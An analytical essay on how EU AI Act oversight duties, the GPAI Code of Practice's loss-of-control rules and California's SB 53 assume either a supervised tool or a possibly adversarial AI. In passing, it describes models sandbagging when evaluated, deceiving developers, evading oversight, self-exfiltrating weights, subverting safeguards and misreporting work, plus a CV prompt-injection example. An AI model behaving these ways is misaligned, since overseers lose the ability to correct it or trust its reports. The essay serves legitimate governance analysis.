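# Supervised tool or potential adversary: how AI law pictures the systems it regulates

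## The two sets of rules and the question between them

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Most of it follows European product safety law, sorting AI systems by their intended use and placing heavier duties on riskier uses. Later in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build products such as chatbots and coding assistants (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

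The two sets of rules call for different precautions. An employer that ranks job applicants with AI will have to put competent people in charge of supervising the system, under Articles 14 and 26 of the Act. The developer of one of the most capable models must assess, among other dangers, whether humans could lose the ability to direct it or shut it down. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also place safety duties on such developers. Supervision is useful if a careful person can find the system's mistakes, while assessing loss of control is useful only if the model might escape the control of the people in charge of it. Both sets of rules can cover the same software, because a hiring product can use one of the most capable models. The question between them is which assumption about that software is right.

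### Who carries the duties

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a *provider* as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A *deployer* is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority for a professional purpose. A software company that sells a program for screening CVs is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses it to screen applicants is a deployer. A job-seeker who uses a chatbot at home to polish a CV is neither a provider nor a deployer.

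The Act also distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained component. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a model becomes a system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

An AI system counts as *high-risk* if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under listed EU product legislation. It also counts if its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which spans eight areas. Point 4 of the list covers recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates, and point 5 covers credit scoring (Future of Life Institute, *Annex III*). The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents determine the intended use.

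Human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance treats a tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk even when recruiters can review and override it, because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. A program that only schedules interviews is not subject to the heavier duties, since it plays no part in selecting candidates.

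The rules for the most capable models classify a model mainly by what it can do, rather than by the intended use that defines the high-risk category. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different systems. It becomes a *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk* when its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can also designate models itself.

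Providers in the systemic-risk category must assess and mitigate the risks that come with those abilities. Most of the large developers do so through the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document from July 2025 that they can use to show compliance. Gardhouse and colleagues list the four risks that every provider following it must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Soares reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code and that Meta has not.

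### One product under both sets of rules

The overlap is easiest to see in an AI agent, a system that pursues a task through many steps, using tools, with limited human involvement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recruitment agent. It screens CVs against the job requirements, ranks the candidates, interviews some of them by chat, books appointments through a calendar and drafts the rejection emails. That is a high-risk use. The paper points out that if the agent runs on another firm's general-purpose model, the law treats the model and the system as separate objects, and different companies may be responsible for each.

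Suppose a software firm builds such an agent on a frontier model (one of the most capable available) and sells it to an employer.

| Party | Legal role | Central duty | Supervising authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Deployer of a high-risk system | Have competent people supervise the agent in use | National authority |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage the agent's risks and build it so that people can supervise it | National authority |
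| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, which under the Code include loss of control | The Commission's AI Office |

Agents have no legal category of their own. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the rules for systems and for models both apply to them, and describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

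Since July 2026, the AI Office has been the only supervisor of most companies that make both the model and the agent, under an amending regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The employer still answers to its national authority, unless it belongs to the same corporate group as the provider. If separate companies make the model and the agent, the amended Act requires them to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the agent's provider needs.

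Such an agreement cannot cover everything. As Gardhouse and colleagues observe, a model developer cannot foresee every risk of connecting the model to particular tools in a particular workplace. The firm that builds the agent knows more about the workplace than the developer does, but less about the model. If anyone knows whether a model tends to behave differently when tested, it would be the developer, who is two contracts away from the recruiter using the agent.

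The overlap may also reach well beyond specialised hiring products. Under draft Commission guidelines of May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues summarise, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the rest of the material suggests such uses are feasible.

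### The two pictures

The *tool picture* is the assumption that an AI system is an instrument with no aims opposed to its user's, and that a competent person can find its faults by checking its outputs. The hiring agent might misread foreign diplomas or mark down applicants with a career gap. On this picture, it makes the same errors whether or not a recruiter is looking, and a recruiter with the right training, enough time and the authority to overrule it can catch and correct them.

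The *adversarial-agent picture* is the assumption that an AI system might act against the people who control it, including by deceiving them or resisting correction. People who plan on this assumption need to believe only that the possibility is serious enough to prepare for, not that every model misbehaves or that any model is conscious or hostile. Checking outputs then gives less assurance, because a system could produce good ones only while someone is checking.

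Both pictures are inferences from the duties the laws impose, since no legislator announced either one. We can infer them by asking what would have to be true of a system for a given duty to protect anybody. For example, a rule that lift owners must have their cables inspected once a year works only if cables wear slowly and the wear is visible. The rule doesn't need to state this assumption, because the yearly interval and the method of inspection already depend on it. A law on AI makes implicit assumptions about AI systems in the same way.

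How people picture an AI system affects how they organise their work around it. A recruiter who sees the agent as a tool will look for wrong rankings and skewed patterns among the rejected applicants, and can rely on the provider's instructions and the agent's stated reasons for a ranking. A safety team that sees the underlying model as a possible adversary will look for differences between how it behaves in testing and in use, and needs evidence that the model could not have shaped, such as logs it cannot edit. An employer expecting ordinary errors sets up a way for applicants to appeal, while a developer expecting resistance has to make sure that the off switch works on a system that is trying to stay on.

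Legal scholars have already looked for unstated assumptions in the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues find that it assumes that AI systems have clear boundaries when they go into use, that their risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides cleanly among human roles. Nannini and colleagues compile much the same list from earlier scholarship. Neither list includes an assumption about the system's aims, which is where the tool picture and the adversarial-agent picture differ.

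Both pictures can appear in a single work. In a footnote, Nannini and colleagues dismiss as science fiction any system that changes its own goals or field of use without outside control. Yet they also list, among the compliance problems of agents, the risk that reinforcement learning (training by reward) produces agents that evade oversight. The two statements are compatible, since an agent could learn to evade oversight while pursuing the goal its developers set. But a reader could easily cite the paper in support of either picture.

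A legal duty is good evidence of what it depends on to succeed, but weaker evidence of what its drafters believed. Lawmakers may want a human supervisor so that someone is answerable for a decision about a person's livelihood, whatever they think about the system's faults. They may also require precautions against an event they consider unlikely, as they do with lifeboats.

### Oversight and control

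Legal texts often conflate oversight and control, which the pictures treat differently. Oversight, in the narrow sense, means observing and judging what a system does, while control means being able to direct or stop it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, find this contrast in management research on company boards, where oversight means monitoring other people's activities and control means being able to start, limit or end them.

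Manheim and Homewood's own definitions add timing. They define control as operational, meaning that people or mechanisms exercise it before or during a system's use to prevent failures. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it serves to detect failures, repair them and create incentives against future ones. They call the two together "supervision". They add that oversight can prevent harm only if there is also control, since an alarm that flags odd behaviour is of little use if nobody can step in.

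In the hiring case, the recruiter can have one ability without the other. If the agent ranks 400 applicants overnight and sends the rejections itself, a recruiter who reads the log in the morning has oversight but no control over those rejections. If the agent must wait for the recruiter's approval, but the screen shows only a score and a button, the recruiter has control on paper and very little to judge by. Manheim and Homewood warn about this second arrangement, in which a person signs off a decision that the computer has in effect already made, because it gives an automated process only "a veneer of human oversight".

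In the Act, *human oversight* means supervision by people able to understand, override and stop the system, so it covers both seeing what the system does and controlling it. In the Code, *loss of control* means humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If the tool picture is right, people who see a problem can usually correct it. The recruiter notices the bad ranking and changes it, and the software doesn't resist. In the adversarial-agent picture, people can lose both abilities at once, because a model that obstructs its own shutdown would also have reason to hide what it is doing from its overseers.

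### Which rules apply now

The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to AI inside regulated products. The Digital Omnibus postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records the final vote on 29 June 2026 and the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines. According to the recitals of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the rules were postponed because the technical standards and the national bodies meant to assess and enforce compliance were late.

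The rules for general-purpose models kept to their schedule. They have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules only on 2 August 2026, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its staff is small. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 people, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team.

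In December 2026, the Commission can already fine the developer of the model inside a hiring agent for neglecting systemic risks, but the Act does not require the employer to supervise the agent until a year later. The high-risk oversight duties therefore have no record of compliance or enforcement, so a test of the law's picture of AI as a supervised tool has to draw on other material.

### Evidence that can test the pictures

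The legal texts show what each duty requires and which assumption it depends on, but not whether that assumption is true. Conceptual argument can help somewhat by addressing whether a system needs goals of its own to act against its controllers, or whether both pictures could be true of one system in different circumstances.

The rest is empirical. Experiments on people bear most directly on the tool picture. Researchers give participants AI recommendations that contain known errors and count how many they catch. A high rate of missed errors would count against relying on human checkers, but would not show anything about the system's aims. Experiments on models bear on the adversarial-agent picture. Researchers put a model in a situation where deceiving or evading its controllers would help it complete its task, and record what it does. These situations are artificial, and a model that recognises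 a test may deceive or evade its controllers more or less often than it otherwise would.

Records of use, such as incident reports, audits and outside reviews of developers' safety claims, avoid the artificiality, but they contain only the faults that somebody noticed and wrote down. A long clean record is fairly reassuring about ordinary errors, which recur whether or not anyone is looking, and much less reassuring about faults that a system conceals.

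## What the deployer's oversight duties assume

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign people to oversee it, support them and act on what they notice. Each duty protects people only if the system behaves in a certain way, although neither article states what kind of thing an AI system is.

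Suppose a supermarket chain receives 400 applications for ten store manager jobs. It buys a program that reads the CVs, scores each from 0 to 100 and lists the main reasons for the score. A recruiter then decides whom to interview. The program counts as high-risk, but it only ranks applicants. Unlike a recruitment agent, it doesn't write emails or book interviews.

### What the recruiter must be able to do

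The fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the provider must enable the supervising person to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Under point (a), the recruiter must be able to understand the program's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, partly to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The recruiter might learn from the provider's documents that the program does worse on foreign diplomas, and might watch for odd results, such as a week in which nobody over 50 reaches the shortlist. This works if the provider knows the limitations and can write them down, and if those limitations still apply when the recruiter uses the program. It also requires faults to stand out, because the recruiter would have no way to notice a wrong ranking that looked like all the others.

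Point (b) concerns automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The recruiter must be able to stay aware of it, for example by reading a sample of CVs before looking at their scores. This is the only one of the five points that concerns a tendency to go wrong, and it concerns the recruiter's tendency rather than the system's. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility for the problem between providers and deployers as asymmetric. Point (b) requires the provider to make awareness possible, not to ensure that the recruiter catches errors. How many errors people still miss when they know about the bias is an empirical question.

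Point (c) requires that the recruiter be able to interpret the output correctly, using the interpretation tools available. For instance, the recruiter has to know whether the difference between scores of 91 and 88 means anything. The program's list of reasons is one such tool. If it gives "five years in retail" as the main reason for a high score, the recruiter will check that the applicant did spend five years in retail and that the job calls for it. Neither check can show whether retail experience produced the score. The duty therefore depends on the explanation accurately describing the calculation, and a recruiter who fully complied with point (c) could still accept a plausible but false explanation.

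Under point (d), the recruiter must also be able to decide not to use the program in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, for example by moving the applicant in 212th place onto the interview list. This requires either time to act before the output takes effect or a way to undo its effects. The recruiter also needs a basis for disagreeing that doesn't come from the program. Here that is the CV, which takes a few minutes to read. Someone supervising a program that summarised 400 video interviews would have to watch the videos or trust the summaries.

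Finally, point (e) calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. If the recruiter stops the ranking program halfway through a batch, the remaining CVs stay in their folder. Stopping is easy because the program has no way to keep running and nothing depends on its finishing. In general, a stop button protects people if pressing it stops the system and the system can be halted in a state that does no harm.

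The strictest form of oversight in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Adding a second person is a sensible remedy for inattention, since two people are less likely than one to overlook the same poor match, but it would do less against an output made to convince anyone who looked at it.

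### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure it follows the provider's instructions when using the program. The employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This rules out a junior assistant who may not change the shortlist and an experienced recruiter who has never learned how the scoring works. To the extent that the employer controls the program's input data, it must check that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the program's purpose.

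These duties assume that the instructions describe the program accurately enough to work from, and that supervisors fall short mainly when they lack skill, authority or time. Training helps against faults that a trained person could recognise.

The employer must then monitor the program "on the basis of the instructions for use". If it has reason to think that following them may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

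The suspension duty shows that the lawmakers did not assume the instructions were infallible. Suppose the recruiter discovers that the program marks down applicants who took time off to care for a child, although according to the documentation it ignores career gaps. The employer has to suspend the program even though everybody followed the instructions. But someone has to notice the problem first, and the instructions largely determine where that person looks. Gardhouse and colleagues observe in a footnote that the extent of the monitoring duty depends on what the instructions contain. An employer that receives instructions with little detail therefore has little to check the program against.

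Article 26 also requires the employer to keep the program's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. The employer must inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and must tell applicants when it uses one in decisions about them. A rejected applicant who knows this can complain, which gives the employer a source of information besides the recruiter's own checks. The logs are a less independent source, because Article 26 does not require that the system be unable to influence what goes into them. For a ranking program, such a requirement would seem unnecessary.

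### Outputs, people and outside attackers

Three of the five points in Article 14(4) concern the system's output, and the other two concern its operation. The difference matters little to the recruiter, who sees the program's operation mostly as a series of scores. People check each output by comparing it with something else, such as the CV, the instructions or the usual results. Nannini and colleagues find that the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, an international guidance standard on human oversight that went to a ballot in November 2025, likewise assumes a bounded system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer.

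Article 14 identifies the human supervisor as the weak point. It includes a warning about over-reliance and in one case requires a second supervisor, while Article 26 requires that supervisors have training and authority. Article 14 also recognizes that the system can have limitations and dysfunctions, but nothing in its list of oversight requirements suggests that these might depend on whether the supervisor is watching.

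Recital 6 of the Act, which the European Union's *EU Akt o umetni inteligenci* gives in Slovene, comes close to stating that AI systems are tools. It says that AI should be a tool for people, with their well-being as its ultimate aim. But a recital explains a law's purpose and imposes no duties. This one also states what AI ought to be, so a reader who feared that some systems were not tools could still agree with it. The deployer's duties are better evidence of what the Act assumes, because they would fail if the systems were not tools.

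The Act does provide for an adversary in Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, but that adversary is a person outside the system. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by third parties to alter their use or performance. For example, a job applicant might attack a program that ranks CVs by hiding an instruction to rank them first in white text on a white background. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the attacks the Act lists, such as data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause an error), are older and more familiar than prompt injection.

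The drafters of the cybersecurity requirement had outside attackers in mind, but complying with it can also protect against an uncooperative model. Nannini and colleagues argue that a written instruction to a model, such as "do not delete files", is not a security control, since the model may or may not follow it. In their view, a provider complies only by placing the limit outside the model. For example, an agent that summarises emails should have a connection that lets it read the inbox but not send or delete anything. Such a limit holds whether the trouble comes from a hidden instruction in an email or from a habit the model picked up in training.

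### When the system acts instead of advising

The ranking program fits these duties well because it only gives advice. The main criticism of Article 14 concerns systems that act. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that its requirements assume a form of control that is hard to establish over AI agents. People would have to be able to follow an agent's behaviour in real time, and it would have to be technically feasible to halt or reverse its actions.

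The argument is about speed, scale and irreversible effects. An automatic kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so somebody has to foresee and specify those events. This will often be impossible for an agent that constantly meets new situations. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, but there may be no such state once the agent has acted on the world. A recruiter cannot unsend the rejection letters an agent sent overnight, and some applicants may already have accepted other jobs.

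None of this requires the agent to have aims opposed to the employer's. The recruiter's checks also fail if an obedient agent works too quickly for anyone to follow. The criticism therefore counts against one assumption of the tool picture, that a competent person can find the faults by checking outputs, but leaves open the other, that the system has no opposed aims. Gardhouse and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly in connection with the Code, which lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of systemic risk but, they argue, offers little concrete guidance on mitigation. To support their doubts about halting an agent, they also cite research on the shutdown problem, the difficulty of designing an agent that will not resist being turned off.

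Part of the difficulty can be addressed in practice by having a person check actions before the agent takes them. Nannini and colleagues hold that reviewing actions afterwards is not enough where their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk. They propose confirmation prompts before high-impact steps, undo functions where feasible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust. To avoid a bottleneck, only the steps that depend on a pending approval would have to wait. The agent could keep booking interviews with shortlisted candidates while the rejection letters awaited the recruiter's approval. However, Gardhouse and colleagues note that close supervision takes away some of the autonomy for which people buy agents.

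A second criticism, made by Gardhouse and colleagues, is that the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. Under Article 14(3), the provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. But the deployer's duty to follow instructions does not plainly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and Gardhouse and colleagues describe the monitoring duty as "passive observation" together with suspension when risks arise. On their reading, if a provider specified that two recruiters must approve every batch of rejections, an employer could leave one competent recruiter in charge without clearly breaking the law.

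The wording of Article 26 supports an employer's critics more than this suggests. Its first paragraph requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions, so if the instructions include the two-recruiter rule, ignoring it looks like a breach. The third paragraph preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which assumes that deployers will implement those measures. Assuming this is still weaker than requiring it, and no court or authority has yet had reason to settle the point. The criticism is right that the duty is unclear, but it probably goes too far in treating deployers as free to ignore what the provider specifies.

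A related gap exists further up the supply chain. The software firm has to help the recruiter interpret outputs, spot failures and understand limitations, which takes detailed knowledge of the underlying model. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act's disclosure rules for model developers are not detailed enough to provide that knowledge. The instructions the employer relies on may therefore describe the model's behaviour poorly, even if they cover the product's interface and test results well.

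If oversight fails for any of these reasons, the supervisor may still take the blame. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the human overseer could become a "liability sponge", taking responsibility for failures they could not realistically prevent. A recruiter with a title, a certificate and a stop button appears to be in control, and an employer or provider might find it convenient to treat them that way.

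### Could Article 14 cover a system that resists?

So far the duties seem to assume a tool, but a defender of Article 14 could reply that the five points are only means to a much wider end. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that may emerge in intended use or foreseeable misuse. The cause of the risk doesn't matter, since an unfairly rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether the system misread a diploma or misled the recruiter about its reasons.

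Other parts of the text support this reading. Oversight has to be effective, and nobody can effectively oversee a system that successfully deceives them. The measures have to be commensurate with the system's level of autonomy, so an agent needs more oversight than a ranking program. "Unexpected performance" is broad enough to include an attempt to get around a restriction. A stop button that the software could disable would not comply with point (e), because it would not allow the system to come to a halt. The Act's definition of an AI system, which Nannini and colleagues quote, refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", so the law is not limited to software whose aims somebody has written down.

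Nannini and colleagues adopt a version of this reading. They describe two ways an agent built on a language model could come to evade oversight. The model may have learned to do so from text containing many examples of people, organisations or AI systems evading oversight, or further training by reward may have reinforced evasion, either directly or because it helped the model score well on something else. In both cases, they argue, the agent might evade its supervisors even when its instructions clearly forbid it. They conclude that a provider cannot satisfy Article 14 by instructing the model to cooperate, and has to constrain it from outside.

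They extend the argument to behaviour that drifts after a product goes on sale, in which they include strategies for getting around oversight. If a provider cannot detect such drift, it cannot show that the system still behaves as it did when the provider assessed it. They argue that a high-risk agent whose provider cannot detect such drift cannot meet the Act's requirements.

This is a reasonable reading of the provider's duties. The text does not exclude a system that resists, and a provider who knew that its product tended to evade supervision could hardly claim that people can oversee it effectively. The reading helps the deployer much less, because a wide aim can make the software firm responsible for harm from an uncooperative system without giving the recruiter a way to detect one. Article 26 provides for training, authority, support and the provider's instructions, but not for evidence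 about the system from a source that the system could not have influenced.

The wide reading also depends on someone raising the possibility that the system might resist oversight. The provider chooses measures to match the risks it has identified. If its risk assessment treats the product as a scoring program with a known error rate, it will build an override button and write a paragraph on automation bias, and both will look proportionate. Article 14 does not require the provider to consider whether the system might mislead its supervisors, whereas the Code requires every provider following it to examine loss of control as a risk. Article 14 is therefore compatible with the adversarial-agent picture, but a provider and an employer could carefully carry out every duty in it without thinking about resistance.

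### Guidance and the draft standard

More detailed rules could close this gap. The Commission promised several sets of guidelines for 2026, including one on the requirements for high-risk systems and another on the obligations of providers and deployers, according to a plan reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Its drafts so far cover related subjects. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help companies work out whether a system is high-risk, but not how to supervise it. The Commission has also drafted a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, an assessment that, according to Gardhouse and Oueslati, private employers' systems do not need. The EU does not yet appear to have issued guidance on the oversight duties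 themselves, though Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own *Human oversight guideline*.

Technical standards will probably matter more. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

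The draft standard prEN 18229-1 originally covered human oversight, along with logging and transparency. Nannini and colleagues discuss oversight evasion in connection with this draft, but its text was confidential when they wrote, so their discussion is not evidence that it contains a rule on evasion. They say they inferred from the Act what the standards will require. Their two training scenarios therefore show what they think any adequate standard must address.

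The draft has since been divided. When Part 1 went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry gave its title as just "Logging". Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) entry shows that this draft was published in Germany on 7 August, with comments open until 7 October.

The published table of contents of Part 3 follows Article 14 closely. DIN lists clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, on reaching a safe state, and on automation bias, where it includes testing as well as the awareness that Article 14 mentions. Other clauses cover how quickly people must react, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. These address part of the criticism about fast-acting agents. No heading mentions evasion, deception or resistance, though the clause on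 identifying risk scenarios would be the natural place for them.

Part 3 is also DIN's closest match to the needs of the software firm, not the supermarket, because it mainly covers organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A deployer will encounter it indirectly, through the provider's instructions.

To make up for the delays, CEN and CENELEC decided to let some of the late drafts skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. They will then address any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If Part 3 takes this route, a request for a clause on oversight evasion would have to wait until after the first version is in use.

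## What the loss-of-control provisions assume

Unlike Articles 14 and 26, the rules in Europe and two American states for developers of the most capable models refer to models that evade control, deceive their developers or copy themselves out of secure storage. Many of these rules would be useful only if models could behave in these ways, but others would be just as useful against an unreliable machine that has no tendency to resist anyone.

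### Recital 110 and Article 55

The AI Act contains little about loss of control. It comes closest in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, which explains the systemic risks of general-purpose models and notes that international approaches have identified a need to watch for "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". *Alignment* is the match between what a model tends to pursue and what its developers or users intend, and *misalignment* is a mismatch.

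The recital contrasts misuse, where a person means to do harm, with control problems that nobody intended. It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. It does not mention deception or resistance to shutdown, and it includes ordinary model reliability among the conditions that influence systemic risk. Someone who sees AI as a supervised tool could accept all of this, because a machine that carries out its instructions incorrectly also creates an unintended control problem.

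Under Article 55, which is binding, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not name loss of control or any other specific risk. An appendix to the Code, citing recital 110, names the risks, so the more adversarial language comes from a voluntary document. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must show that it complies with Article 55 in some other way.

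### How the Code defines loss of control

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whatever the cause. A second sentence lists possible sources:

- misalignment with human intent or values
- self-reasoning, which includes a model's ability to know whether someone is evaluating it
- self-replication and self-improvement
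- deception
- resistance to goal modification, such as obstructing retraining
- power-seeking, or acquiring more access or resources than a task needs
- creating or improving AI models autonomously

Deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking usually involve acting against the people in charge, but self-replication does not have to. A model could copy itself onto a hundred servers because a user told it to, and its developer might still be unable to shut down every copy.

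A signatory must write scenarios of how control could be lost, evaluate the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It must also define risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It may proceed with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

Signatories must base the tiers on the model's capabilities and may also include its propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways). A model that could disable its own monitoring can therefore reach a higher tier even if it has never tried to, which fits the adversarial-agent picture. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that can't be fully assessed with the available data.

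### Deception, insiders and safety margins

The Code's glossary defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". That wording does not require an intention to deceive. An AI hiring agent that always reported checking an applicant's references when it had not would systematically produce false beliefs, even if it had just picked up the phrase from its training data. But the glossary also includes behaviour that serves goals involving the evasion of oversight. Its example is a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately does worse than it could, whereas an ordinary error would not depend on whether the model was being tested.

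Appendix 3.2 applies this concern to the evaluations themselves. Evaluators must minimise the risk of *under-elicitation*, or failing to bring out everything a model can do. For example, they would underrate a coding model if they gave it no way to run its code. They must also minimise the risk of deception by the model, such as *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. Both problems make scores too low, and the Code suggests the same remedies for both, including better tools, more computing power and further training on the task. Evaluators would need most of these techniques even if no model ever sandbagged. Only the explicit requirement to guard against deception depends on picturing the model as an adversarial agent.

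Where appropriate, the Code also gives evaluators evidence that a recruiter lacks: the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so the Code suggests filtering out training data that might encourage this mismatch. Providers must also report the limitations of their safeguards. For instance, the Code mentions that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later cases harder to identify.

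The Code's most adversarial language is about security. The European Commission's glossary defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. Its examples include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights (the learned numbers that make it up) out of secure storage. Appendix 4.4 requires protection against self-exfiltration and sabotage by models. It prescribes background checks for staff with access to unreleased weights, and it prescribes that models be kept in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that limit what a program can reach. Unlike a background check, which gives an employer a reason to trust someone, a sandbox restricts a model however well it has behaved so far.

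Even these precautions are useful if the model is not adversarial. A sandbox also limits the damage from accidents, such as a coding agent running the wrong command. The Code's definition of exfiltration covers theft by an unauthorised person as well as copying by the model, and its definition of insider threats includes accidental leaks. Calling models "hostile" therefore assumes more about them than is needed to justify the security measures.

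Measure 4.1 requires signatories to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. Among other uncertainties, the margin must allow for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Engineers add margins to bridges to allow for weak steel and heavy lorries. Unlike these hazards, whoever subverts a safeguard may deliberately look for the weakest point.

The measure does not specify who would subvert the safeguards. Elsewhere, the Code's examples of adversarial pressure are jailbreaking (wording requests to get round a model's restrictions) and fine-tuning attacks (retraining a model to remove those restrictions), both of which people carry out. But Measure 5.1 lists defences against "a model's ability to subvert its other safety mitigations" among emerging techniques. The drafters evidently had both human attackers and models in mind.

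### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It places further duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk by both its size and its cause. The model must materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, it must be doing one of the following:

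- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The word "evading" suggests that the model does something to get away. A driver can lose control of a skidding car, but nobody would say that the car had evaded the driver. But the law does not define "evading" or require any goal or intention. A court might apply the word to a model that kept running because of a software fault, though that would stretch the word's ordinary meaning.

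The duty to report incidents more clearly assumes that the model may be an adversary. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Most kinds of incident require actual harm. Loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. But a developer must report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring even if nobody has been hurt, as long as the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

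This difference remained after legislators narrowed the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators had limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. They did not add this condition to the deception category, which works as an early warning because a developer whose monitoring has been subverted can no longer rely on it to find other problems.

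The category covers only cases where a model deceives its developer, so deceiving a user does not count. If a hiring agent tells a recruiter that it read 400 CVs when it read 40, the recruiter has been misled about the basis of every ranking, but the model's developer has no deception incident to report.

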